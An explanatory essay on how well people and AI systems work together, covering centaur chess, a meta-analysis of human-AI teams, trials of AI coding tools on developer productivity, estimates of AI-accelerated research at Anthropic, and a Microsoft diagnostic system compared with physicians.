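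In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded that the amateurs' skill in using the computers had mattered more than the grandmasters' knowledge of chess or the power of the hardware. The amateurs seem to have been good at deciding which positions the programs should examine more deeply, and which program to rely on when their results differed.

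Teams of people and chess programs kept an advantage over programs alone for some years. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 tournament, mixed teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Programs are now so strong that a person can rarely improve on their moves. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult any program, nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. If chess is a draw with good play on both sides, neither a person nor a better program can add much at that level.

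### When two judges are worse than one

Chess is only one game, and its strongest players chose to take part. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the unaided group to about the 74th percentile. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. For most of these tasks, people would have got better results by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better.

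The outcome depended heavily on which partner was stronger. If the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

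If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88 per cent of the time on the hotel reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. A person who always knew which answer to trust could reach those scores. People came fairly close on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. This is because, on the same assumption, the AI would have been right in about 69 per cent of the cases where they disagreed. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

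In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Licklider proposed close to the same division of labour, and it seems to work badly once the machine's judgement is better than the person's. Only three of the experiments assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but could easily have been due to chance.

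Results were also better for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than for decisions, though the gain of 0.19 standard deviations wasn't statistically significant. These experiments mostly predate widespread use of language models. They also leave out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where Licklider and Engelbart hoped for the largest gains.

### Programmers

Software development is a better test of current practice, because programmers use AI every day and much of their work is open-ended. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on large projects they knew well. According to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, each developer listed real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones could be done with AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had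 expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

The trial was small, and these developers probably had less to gain than most because they already knew the code well. But their mistake about their own speed shows that people's reports of how much AI helps them can be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

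METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, according to Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. If the developers who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. According to a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, the researchers thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but had only very weak evidence of how much.

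One solution is to give everybody AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. The comparison measures the improvement from one model to the next on a single task, so it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

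In larger datasets, some of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing it. Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School studied more than 100,000 developers. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents working alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741 per cent and changes submitted for review by 65 per cent, but software releases by only 20 per cent.

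Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of why. If developers write code 8.4 times as fast but release software only 1.2 times as fast, writing code must have been about 19 per cent of the work. Extra lines aren't necessarily useful, so the real speed-up in writing may be smaller. If developers write code only twice as fast, writing it must have been about a third of the work.

Checking seems to take up part of the rest. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. In the formula, the agents raised f, the share of the work that the machine does, but people spent more time checking.

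The largest gains may be inside AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The estimate didn't come from a controlled trial, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). thezvi says the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much the remaining human work slows the research down.

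People still have work to do in other areas too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Diagnosis

Bush imagined a physician, puzzled by a patient, using the memex to run through a trail of similar cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a case itself. It starts with the patient's complaint, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis.

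IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was right 83.2 per cent of the time on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. The system also chose tests that would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

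All the cases were simulated. The physicians could consult reference materials but worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams would usually handle cases this difficult. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 78.9 per cent on these cases with only a short prompt, so most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model.

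These results compare the system with physicians working without it, so they don't show how well a physician would do with its help. On the difficult cases, if the system's and the physician's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right 89 per cent of the time, so even a physician who always knew when to overrule the system would add only about six percentage points to its accuracy. A physician who overruled it in one case in five, chosen at random, would lower accuracy to about 74 per cent.

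The best direct evidence comes from a 2024 randomised trial of an older model, GPT-4, by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only the usual resources had 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Access to it hardly helped the physicians, apparently because they often didn't follow its diagnoses. They had no training in how to use it, so better instructions might have closed some of the gap.

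Microsoft plans to try its system with consenting patients at a Boston hospital, alongside their standard care, and to compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. That will show how often the two differ for real patients. To find out what doctors gain from the system, researchers will also have to show its recommendations to some doctors before they decide.
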